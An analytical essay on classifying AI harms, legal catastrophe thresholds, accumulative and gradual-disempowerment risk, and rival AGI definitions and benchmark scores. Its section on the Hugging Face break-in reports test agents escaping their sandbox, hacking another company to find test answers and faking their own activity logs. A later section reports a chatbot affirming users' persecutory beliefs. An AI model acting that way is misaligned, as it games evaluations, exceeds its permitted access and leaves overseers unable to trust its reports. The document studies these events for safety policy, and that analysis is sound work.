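The last question matters most in deciding the category. An accident that kills 60 people is still an ordinary harm in the sense used here because, although death is irreversible for each victim, the country recovers. A serious worldwide harm from which humanity recovers is a global catastrophe. If humanity could not recover, the next step is to ask how much of its future has been lost.

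Whether a harm crosses a legal threshold may depend on details that have nothing to do with how bad the harm was.

### A biased hiring system

Suppose many employers use the same software to screen job applicants, and over several years it wrongly rejects 200,000 people because of their race or sex. They lose an average of $10,000 each in earnings, or $2 billion in total. The extent is large, though far from worldwide. The severity varies, since some applicants soon find other work while others lose a career. Courts can order compensation and employers can replace the software, but nobody can give people back the years they lost. Society can recover, so this is a serious but ordinary harm.

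Discrimination by recruitment software that cost applicants $2 billion in wages would not be a catastrophic risk under SB 53, even though the loss is twice the law's $1 billion threshold. Discrimination is not one of the law's three routes to catastrophic risk, lost wages may not count as property, and the software may well not be a frontier model. The EU AI Act does cover recruitment software, but as a "high-risk" use, a category that is separate from systemic risk and has no casualty threshold. Whether many such harms could add up to something much worse is a separate question.

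### A $2 billion cyberattack

Suppose a cyberattack shuts down companies in several countries and does $2 billion in damage, with no deaths. The financial loss is the same as in the hiring case, but it occurs within days. Most of it is reversible, because firms can restore their systems and insurers can cover some of the cost. If the attack also closed hospitals and patients died, it would be more severe, but the affected countries would still recover.

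The White House estimated that the 2017 NotPetya attack caused more than $10 billion in damage, and the world economy kept functioning. Judged by the four questions, the imagined attack is also an ordinary harm, reaching at most a hundredth of the threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

The attack's damage would be well over SB 53's threshold, but the law covers cyberattacks only when a frontier model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang directed the model at each stage, the attack would probably fall outside the definition. A thousand unconnected attacks causing $2 million each would not qualify either, because the statute requires a single incident.

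### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. AI agents running on those models escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to look for answers to the test. No person had told them to do this. About 700 agents took part, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

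The Hugging Face incident did little harm. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and copied some private test data into a public dataset, but that the incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, describe "limited monetary harm and no physical injury". The break-in reached a few companies, which could replace passwords and rebuild servers, though nobody can reliably take back data once it has been public. By all four questions, the harm was ordinary, and much smaller than that of the imagined $2 billion attack.

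Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, reported at the time that OpenAI had called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident". The phrase fairly described how new the event was, but it did not indicate how much damage the agents did.

The break-in's implications for future incidents are a separate and more worrying matter. OpenAI later called it a "warning shot", evidence that without proper safeguards, capable agents can now get around technical controls, work together through unapproved channels and take dangerous actions that no human directed. An agent with the same abilities and a more harmful aim might do far more damage.

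How much the break-in should raise anyone's estimate of a disaster depends on why it happened. If the test environment was easy to escape and the task pushed the agents hard towards hacking, the break-in is mainly evidence of a badly run test. If the environment was well secured, it is evidence that agents are hard to contain. In July, Arnold and Llerena listed how secure the environment was and how hard the task pushed the agents among the questions that outsiders could not yet answer. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, which makes it harder to blame one company's carelessness.

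California did not require OpenAI to report any of this. Jonathan Snow, a state emergency-services official, told legislators on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold". SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require that someone has already been harmed. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

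Arnold and Llerena thought this last condition would be the hardest to satisfy, because the break-in was so far from causing mass injury or damage. They were also unsure whether the agents had deceived anyone. Mission Local reports that investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This makes the case for deception stronger. The condition about risk is also debatable, because an unsupervised cyberattack is one of the three routes in the statute and the agents had just carried one out.

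### Low thresholds and strong language

Fifty deaths is a very low threshold compared with extinction, but lawmakers have good reasons to use a low one. Officials can count deaths and add up damage. Nobody could enforce a law that applied only after humanity had lost most of its future, and a court could hardly rule on the value of that future.

SB 53's duties begin before anyone is hurt, because the law covers risks as well as harms. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. Weapons, unsupervised attacks and escape from control also feature in many arguments about extinction, so a developer checking for the catastrophes the law covers may notice signs of an existential one.

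The present threshold may even be too high to catch warning signs. Arnold and Llerena point out that if companies report only massive damage or loss of life, the government learns little it would not have known anyway. They would require developers to report model theft and loss of control even when no harm follows. Because the existing laws require little more than a date and a short description, they think developers could report a wide range of incidents with little effort, while more burdensome disclosures would apply to narrower categories.

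The opposing argument is that officials could receive more reports than they can use. A spokesperson for California's emergency-services office told Mission Local that the state does not mean SB 53 to cover every security breach at an AI company. That is reasonable in general, but a rule that misses the Hugging Face break-in leaves out the kind of event a government would most want to hear about. OpenAI itself has asked California to toughen the law. In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced further steps towards mandatory safety standards.

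Meeting a low threshold does not make a harm existential, however. A single airliner crash can kill more than 50 people, and the case for preventing one doesn't depend on the fate of future generations. Parfit's argument for treating extinction as a special case doesn't apply to a disaster from which society recovers. Using "catastrophic risk" for both kinds of harm can also make a serious danger look acceptable, because a statement that the risk is low could refer to either. A company might reasonably tolerate a one in a thousand chance of an accident that kills 60 people, as many industries do, but nobody should tolerate the same chance of killing everyone.

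Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, first proposed a stricter bill, SB 1047, aimed at models that could cause mass death or cripple public infrastructure. Critics dismissed such dangers as science fiction, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. After the break-in, Wiener told Mission Local that "we were right, and the critics were wrong". He was right that AI systems would soon break out of their developers' control and attack other organizations. But nobody was hurt, so whether they could cause mass death is still a matter of inference.

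## Checking whether smaller harms could add up to an existential catastrophe

A biased hiring system or a $2 billion cyberattack is an ordinary harm on its own. But a society could suffer many such harms, and each could leave it less able to cope with the next. If enough of them could together destroy most of humanity's future, people who treat ordinary harms as separate from existential risk might miss an existential catastrophe as it builds up.

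### Decisive and accumulative risk

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In a decisive catastrophe, one abrupt event kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The usual example is a superintelligence with the wrong goal, such as Bostrom's imagined machine that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken the systems society depends on, until a shock causes a collapse from which society cannot recover.

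The damage also spreads differently. A single misaligned superintelligence can disrupt every important system, and each success makes it harder to stop. In the accumulative case, many AI systems each disrupt part of society, and the danger comes from these disruptions worsening one another. Society may partly recover from several of them and still become more fragile.

This conflicts with Toby Ord's use of the word "catastrophe". He means a "single decisive event", not a combination of events that is "bad in sum", and he thinks an existential catastrophe must be the moment at which humanity failed. But Ord recognizes that some threats build up slowly. Kasirzadeh notes that Ord describes climate change as the sum of small effects from everyone's choices.

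Ord's usage could leave out setbacks that amount to an existential catastrophe only in combination. If each setback in a series destroys 10% of the remaining expected value of humanity's future, none comes close to the loss of half or more that Greaves's definition requires, but seven together destroy about 52% of the original value (1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52). Ord could pick out one setback as the point where humanity failed, but anyone trying to prevent the loss would have needed to work on the others too.

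### A collapse in 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative view with a thought experiment set in 2040, which she calls the "perfect storm MISTER" after the initials of the harms. The table shows the situation before the shock and what each harm contributes afterwards.

| Harm | Before the shock | After the shock |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Deepfakes and personalized propaganda make rational public debate nearly impossible | False stories divide people and hinder efforts to restore order |
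| Insecurity | Criminals control networks of hacked household devices, small laboratories design pathogens, and people cannot tell real documents from fakes | The shock itself is an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents |
| Surveillance and erosion of trust | Democracies and autocracies both watch their citizens, who censor themselves | Distrust makes cooperation harder |
| Economic destabilization | AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth | Unstable markets crash, and riots follow |
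| Rights infringement | AI systems collect personal data constantly and profile people unfairly | No separate role |

The blackouts cut off essential services for billions of people. Faults that had seemed minor in other AI systems now cause failures to spread through health care and communications. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

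How the harms interact matters more than how many there are. A society with stable markets and a public that believed official announcements might get through the same blackout. By contrast, the engineered pathogens play no further part in the scenario after the attack, so the collapse would go much the same way without them.

Kasirzadeh calls the attack on the grids the tipping point, but it is only the trigger. The threshold is the level of fragility at which society could no longer recover from such an attack, and she leaves its value for others to work out. A simple model with invented numbers shows the difference. Let D be the accumulated damage. Each year, existing damage causes new damage equal to 10% of D, while repairs remove a share of D. That share is 15% when damage is close to zero, and it falls by one percentage point for every 10 units of damage, because a weakened society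 repairs itself more slowly. So

yearly change in D = 0.10 × D − (0.15 − 0.001 × D) × D

The damage, D, stays constant at 50, shrinks below 50 and grows above it. A cyberattack that adds 20 units does no lasting harm if damage was at 20, because damage rises only to 40 and then falls. If damage was already at 40, the same attack raises it to 60, and it keeps growing. Nobody has measured the real quantities, and Kasirzadeh calls for computer simulations and better monitoring to find out where such thresholds might lie.

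The scenario is weakest at its end. Kasirzadeh describes a world in which recovery is extremely difficult and irreversible collapse is possible, but doesn't explain why the survivors could never rebuild. She answers the objection that earlier civilizations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects by saying that today's world is much more closely connected, as COVID-19 showed. That explains why a disaster would spread but not why it would last, and the world economy recovered from COVID-19. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people live in many places and circumstances, so some might adapt even after an unprecedented global disaster. Anyone who predicts an existential outcome has to explain why those people would fail to adapt.

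### Existential risk factors

A harm can also be what Ord calls an existential risk factor, which makes some other catastrophe more likely or harder to survive. The standard example is a war between great powers. Humanity might well recover from the war itself, but it could push countries to develop or use weapons that do irreparable damage.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe several ways that harms from the AI of the early 2020s could lead to an existential catastrophe. Misinformation about masks and vaccines could weaken the response to a pandemic much worse than COVID-19. Political polarization, which social media algorithms can increase, could prevent legislatures from passing laws against serious dangers. Companies or states racing to build better AI could get used to neglecting safety, and still be neglecting it when they build AGI.

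Suppose the chance of an engineered pandemic this century is 10%, and the chance that humanity would never recover if one happened is 1%. The existential risk is then 0.10 × 0.01, or 0.1%. If misinformation doubled the chance of never recovering, the risk would be 0.2%. Misinformation would be a risk factor that added 0.1 percentage points to existential risk, although the pandemic would still be the catastrophe.

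This claim is more modest than Kasirzadeh's and easier to defend, because it relies on dangers that researchers already recognize. Much of her scenario fits it too. If the wars in it finally ruin civilization, then manipulation and job loss were risk factors for war. But Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen do not estimate the size of any of the effects. They also deliberately leave out most of the ways AI could reduce existential risk, so they do not show that AI increases that risk overall.

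Surveillance could be a direct cause of existential catastrophe as well as a risk factor. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen point out that it makes a lasting, repressive autocracy more likely, and such a regime would itself be an existential catastrophe on Ord's definition.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow route to catastrophe that needs no final shock. Economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people take them up. As AI replaces human labour and thinking, this dependence weakens, and people lose influence over the institutions that run their lives.

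A loss of influence in one area can cause losses in others. For example, companies that no longer need workers can use their profits to lobby for laws that favour automation, and AI-made culture can persuade people to hand over more decisions. None of this requires an AI system to seize power or suddenly become much more capable. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if people could never get their influence back, the result would be an existential catastrophe. The idea reached a wide audience in October 2026, when CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* quoted one researcher calling it "a civilization-scale problem".

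States funded by oil revenue offer a partial precedent. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that such governments have little reason to look after their citizens because they don't depend on their citizens' labour, and that a government funded by AI taxes would be in the same position. The paper also claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman. Many Saudis and Omanis live comfortably but have little say in how their countries are run, so prosperity would not prove that people still had influence.

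The researcher Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, replies that humans would still own capital after AI had taken their jobs. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to the owners of capital, and aligned AI could invest it for them. Humans would also still be the customers for the culture AI produced. Since few people own much capital, Davidson expects economic power to become much more concentrated, but he doubts that everyone would lose it. Perhaps a few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies. With truthful AI advisers, they would know if they were about to lose control, and they are few enough to agree on a way to prevent it. Davidson guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

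His reply assumes that owners would keep real control of their property. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, doubts that property rights would last in such a world, and argues that if AI systems could own capital, they would end up with all of it. Formal authority can also outlast real power. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends them. English kings, however, lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, not through unnoticed drift.

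Even if Davidson is right, the outcome could be an existential catastrophe, because a small group that held power permanently might destroy most of the future's value, depending on how it ruled. Davidson also finds one version of the original argument more convincing than he expected. In this version, AI systems are somewhat misaligned but do not seek power, and most people prefer flattering systems to truthful ones. People who hand more control to AI gain an advantage over those who hand over less, so humanity's share of the world's resources keeps shrinking.

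Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for considering only feedback that makes things worse. People who lose jobs or freedom also organize, strike and vote. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. The European Union's stronger social protections may also soften the effects of job loss, so Jedlička expects different regions to follow different paths instead of one worldwide decline.

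This makes a smooth, unopposed loss of influence less likely, but the historical examples only show that people resist. They don't show that resistance succeeds. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived. Strikes also give workers less leverage when their employers no longer need them.

### Four tests for an accumulation claim

Sienicki and Sienicki require separate support for the claims that a first failure will occur, that it will spread, that safeguards will fail, and that no realistic chance of recovery will remain. Their approach suggests four tests for any claim that smaller harms will add up to an existential catastrophe.

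1. **There is a named mechanism.** Someone can explain how each step leads to the next, all the way to a permanent loss.
2. **The harms compound.** Each makes the others worse or harder to repair. Ten unrelated harms that each cut incomes by 1% cut them by just under 10% in total, and the damage stops there.
3. **There is a point past which recovery fails.** Someone can describe that point and say why people could not return from it.
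4. **Correction is failing.** Evidence shows that courts, elections, regulators, competitors or protesters are not repairing the damage as fast as it grows.

One claim about a point of no return comes from *The enrichment paradox* (2026), which presents a mathematical model of dependence on AI. The model assumes that people need existing ability and practice to learn, and that they forget skills they don't use. In the model, human ability holds up until AI capability passes a critical level of about 0.85, then collapses in a way that is hard to reverse. The paper also cites a finding that doctors who had used AI for 12 weeks to help find growths in the colon detected them 21% less often once it was taken away.

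The finding shows that skills can fade quickly, but not that the doctors could never relearn them. The 0.85 comes from the model, not from observing a society. Losing a skill is also not always a serious loss. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation.

Kasirzadeh's scenario includes a mechanism by which smaller harms could add up to an existential catastrophe, and most of the harms in it compound. But it does not specify the point at which recovery fails, and because it is set in 2040, it is not evidence that correction is failing now.

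### Applying the tests to misinformation

Misinformation could add to existential risk because people who cannot agree on the facts may fail to act together against a pandemic or a war. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe a cycle in which polarization helps misinformation spread, and misinformation in turn increases polarization. Convincing fakes also let people dismiss genuine evidence as fake.

Researchers have some evidence about whether correction is working. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand, or at most about 1,500, had severe potential to distort beliefs. In some, Claude confirmed users' elaborate beliefs that others were persecuting them. In a separate analysis of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe cases became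 more common between late 2024 and late 2025.

Users rated these conversations more positively than average. This is worrying because developers use ratings to train AI systems, so a signal meant to correct a system's behaviour could make the problem worse. But the study covers one company's chatbot, and the rise might reflect a change in who was giving ratings. The researchers also mainly measured the potential for harm, not how often people ended up with false beliefs. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which is a sign that at least one AI developer is looking for the problem.

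Nobody has shown how much misinformation a society can absorb before it permanently loses the ability to establish facts. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* raises the possibility that society's grasp of the facts has already slipped too far for people to recognize the problem and coordinate a response. If so, people could pass the point of no return without knowing it, but that possibility is not evidence that they have. For now, misinformation is better described as an existential risk factor.

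### Applying the tests to job loss

Unemployment by itself does not lead to an existential catastrophe, but it could contribute to one if, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, people who lose their economic value also lose their political influence. The harms could compound, because the owners of AI could use their growing wealth to block the taxes that would support everyone else. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, corporate resistance to taxation is one reason a universal basic income falls short.

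Job loss also has a more plausible point of no return than misinformation. It would come when governments no longer needed their citizens' work or taxes, and citizens could no longer remove those governments by voting, striking or rebelling. This is why the token-tax paper proposes that governments start taxing AI use before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. But nobody knows how much job loss it would take to reach that point, or whether job loss would stop elections from working.

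There is little sign so far that correction has failed. Workers can still organize. Jedlička cites the Writers Guild of America, the Hollywood writers' union, whose members went on strike in 2023 partly to demand limits on AI and won some. Governments can still tax AI companies, and voters can still replace governments. Higher unemployment alone would not make the claim much stronger, but it would be much stronger if there were also evidence that rich AI companies were repeatedly defeating popular measures to help workers who lost their jobs.

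### Whether any harm could count as existential

Someone with enough imagination could describe a chain of events leading from almost any harm to the end of civilization. For example, a biased hiring system could make people angry enough to elect a reckless leader, who then starts a nuclear war. If "existential" covered every harm with a story like this, people could no longer use the word to decide what to work on.

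Long stories are also less likely than they sound. If a story has six steps and each has a 50% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has a 1.6% chance. If each step has a 10% chance, the whole story has a one in a million chance. Someone who is vague about the steps can therefore be wrong about the overall probability by a factor of more than 10,000.

The four tests exclude most such stories. Biased hiring software could contribute to distrust, but nobody has described a point past which courts and employers could no longer correct the problem. The software is still worth fixing because it harms applicants. A fatal crash involving a self-driving car fails an earlier test, because one crash does not normally make the next more likely.

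The tests could also exclude true claims. People may be able to prove that recovery has become impossible only when it is too late to act. Davidson thinks people can respond to gradual disempowerment as it emerges, when they will understand it better and have more powerful AI to help. That is reasonable if warning signs appear while voters and governments can still act on them, but waiting is riskier if influence is much easier to lose than to regain.

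Governments can look for those signs without first deciding that a harm is existential. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that would each monitor one part of society and share what they found, much as financial regulators watch for threats to the whole banking system. These bodies could track, for example, whether people can still overturn bad automated decisions, or whether each disruption takes longer to repair than the last.

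## Deciding whether a system counts as AGI

Defining AGI as roughly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks leaves open which tasks count, which people to compare the AI with, and how to weigh its strengths against its weaknesses. Companies and researchers answer these questions differently, so a system can meet one definition of AGI and fall well short of another, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the clearest example of this so far.

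### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud proposed an early definition of AGI in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, cited in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). The term caught on because some computer scientists thought their field had become too narrow. IBM's Deep Blue, for example, had beaten the world chess champion but could only play chess. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes "AGI" as an attempt to return to the original goal of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, took the term as an insult to other AI researchers, and points out that "narrow" projects such as game-playing later helped the whole field.

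In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd credits the researcher Ben Goertzel with introducing the term "AGI" around 2007. That year Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their definition doesn't mention humans, and Goertzel told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point". Most later definitions still use the human level, and Todd thinks this makes sense because an AI with a narrower range than a person remains a tool, while one that could do almost everything a person can would be more like a new supply of workers.

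### Generality and performance

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Levels of AGI*, which grades systems separately on generality and performance. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak** | A chess program that plays badly | GPT-2, an early language model |
| **Strong** | A pocket calculator, or Deep Blue | A system as good as skilled people at most cognitive tasks |

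A calculator beats any human at arithmetic, but nobody would call it AGI, because it can't do other tasks, such as translating a sentence. GPT-2 could attempt a story, a translation or a sum, but it did most of them badly. Whether its successors count as AGI depends on how well the definition requires a system to perform.

Morris and colleagues rate AI systems on six levels: No AI, Emerging, Competent, Expert, Virtuoso and Superhuman. An Emerging system is as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A Competent one matches at least the median skilled adult, an Expert one reaches the 90th percentile, and a Superhuman one outperforms everyone. From Competent up, systems are compared with people who have the relevant skill, because beating a randomly chosen person at translation would prove little. The levels cover a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

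Scientific American points out that the paper does not specify which tasks to use or how many a system must handle to count as general. Suppose a system beats the median skilled adult at 80 tasks out of 100 and does worse than almost anyone at the other 20. It is Competent if "a wide range" means most tasks, but not if it means nearly all of them.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig avoid the difficulty by setting almost no minimum standard for performance. In a 2023 essay, they said AGI was already here because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that predicting the next word in a text takes considerable knowledge of the world, so a system that masters language can attempt an open-ended set of tasks. People don't depend on language in the same way, since someone who loses the ability to speak after a brain injury may still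 play chess or do mathematics. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects that a truly intelligent system would not have to read the entire internet first.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig are right that language models were general in a way chess programs never were. But if AGI arrived by 2023, we can't use the word to distinguish the models of 2026 from their much weaker predecessors.

### Outperforming people at work

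In OpenAI's 2018 charter, AGI means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system meets this definition only if it handles a broad range of work, does it better than people, and needs little supervision. It does not have to be conscious or think as people do.

The word "most" in the charter is vague. Todd takes it to mean that employers would prefer an AI for almost any job, which is stricter than the wording. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes a more exact test from Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, who prefers the term "transformative AI". An AI passes the test for a given job if an employer would hire it based on its work, without knowing it was an AI. To count as transformative, it must pass for 50% of jobs, weighted by money.

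Whether a system passes the charter's test can depend on how jobs are weighted. If AI outperformed people in 30% of jobs, and those jobs earned 55% of all wages, it would pass if jobs were weighted by pay but fail if they all counted equally. A system that could do every office job but couldn't control a robot might also fail in an economy with enough manual workers, such as builders, nurses and cooks.

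An economic test measures something people care about, and a company can't pass it by doing well on puzzles. Hendrycks and colleagues nonetheless keep economic value out of their definition, pointing out that the iPhone has generated billions of dollars without being generally intelligent.

### A battery of cognitive tests

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. To measure this, they draw on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities based on a century of test results. They chose ten abilities, weighted them equally, and set tasks to test each one. A system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

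| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Neither model scored any points on the long-term memory tasks, which would be easy for most people. For example, a user might ask for the ending of a story they shared yesterday, or expect the system to follow a format they agreed on earlier in the week. Developers often work around this weakness by having a model process a very long text at once, which Hendrycks and colleagues call a "capability contortion". They think this makes a system look more general than it is and breaks down on work lasting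 days or weeks.

The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues is the most specific of those compared here, and anyone can repeat the tests. But it rests on a disputed theory. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, in machines or in people, because different abilities can conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but plan badly. The standard is also high, as Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents mastery of everything tested, so many well-educated adults would presumably fall short.

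### Why an average hides uneven abilities

Researchers call a profile like GPT-5's "jagged" because the model is excellent at some things and very poor at others. An average score hides this unevenness. A system that scored 60% on all ten abilities would have the same average as one that scored 100% on six and zero on four, but the second might be unable to finish any task that needed one of the missing four. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a system with a perfect score on everything except long-term memory would get 90% and still have a form of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile.

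Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, builds the penalty for unevenness into the score. If s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten ability scores, the general formula is

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. At p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, found by multiplying the ten scores together and taking the tenth root. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-5 drops from 58% to 24%, and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%. (The 58% is a point higher than the total Hendrycks and colleagues published.)

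Fourati also considers an imaginary successor to GPT-5 that differs only in scoring 30% instead of zero for storing long-term memories. The ordinary average would rise from 58% to 61%, but the geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%, because it is far more sensitive to improvements in the weakest score than in a strong one.

A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so Fourati gets 16% for GPT-5 by replacing the zero with a tiny positive number. A different tiny number would give a different result, so the exact figures deserve some caution. How heavily to penalize a weakness also depends on what the system is for. Poor memory would ruin an AI project manager but might not matter much in a system that looks for software flaws. An uneven system could be very useful, or very dangerous, without being AGI.

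### The claims of September 2026

At Astra's launch on 3 September, Greg Brockman left users to decide whether the model met the definition of AGI, although he believed that OpenAI had reached it, Fried reported. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, connected the announcement to the more concrete definition in OpenAI's charter.

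Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. It was his second announcement of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. In March he had cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. In August he told investors that the milestone was senseless and that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks, which seems inconsistent with calling it general. OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, so Huang had a commercial interest in praising it.

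Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus co-authored the Hendrycks definition, but *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, accuses him of then switching to ten requirements he had set in a bet. Several of those look more like requirements for superintelligence. Forrester thinks critics keep making the requirements harder. That complaint is fair if someone changes the test after a system passes it, but it doesn't support Huang's claim, because he never named a test.

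In *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, the Chinese commentator 吴 (2026) treats "Astra is AGI" as a technical claim that its supporters can back with a definition and test results, whereas 吴 considers Brockman's closing line, "Welcome to the AGI era", a judgement about history that no result could refute.

### What the two ARC-AGI-3 scores measure

The most widely reported evidence for the claims was Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan a solution. ARC Prize, which runs the test, confirms scores of 62.7% and 99.9% in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It got both scores from the same model, using different supporting software, known as a "harness", for each.

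The 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's standard harness, which gives models from every company the same minimal interface. During a game, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The 99.9% comes from a harness that uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available.

Memory made more difference than reasoning effort. With OpenAI's features on and reasoning set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7%, well above its best result in the standard harness. ARC Prize had also tested about 500 members of the public. With OpenAI's features and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer moves than the median participant on 96% of levels.

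OpenAI had argued for such features before Astra's release, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Turning them on is not cheating, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, because any developer can use them. ARC Prize replies that a shared interface allows a fair comparison between companies, and that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The same problem arises when testing people. As a commenter on Todd's essay points out, a mathematician with pencil and paper is far more capable than one without.

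The higher score is the better guide to what people can do with Astra, since they will use it with its memory switched on, but the lower score is better for comparing models. Many reports, including TNW's, compare Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol used the standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's lower score, 62.7%, and Sol's 7.8%. That is still a very large improvement, especially as ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores below 0.5% for those two models, which had been the leading ones a few months earlier.

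ARC Prize called Astra a major advance but said "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. When ARC Prize launched the test, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The Hendrycks definition supports this caution because it counts such puzzles under reasoning, where GPT-5 already had 7 points out of 10. Full marks for reasoning would have raised GPT-5's total only from 57% to 60%.

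### The newest models under each definition

OpenAI's next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in November, although users were still reporting failures, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, adds that the model reached that score only with OpenAI's features enabled. The test can no longer show improvement in that setup. The table shows whether the strongest models of late 2026 count as AGI under each definition.

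| Definition | What it measures | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Whether a system can attempt an open-ended range of tasks | AGI since 2023 |
| Morris and colleagues | Breadth, and rank among skilled adults | At least Emerging; Competent depends on which tasks count |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming people at most valuable work | Not shown |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten cognitive abilities | No published score since GPT-5's 57% |
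| ARC Prize | Learning any skill as efficiently as people do | Not shown |

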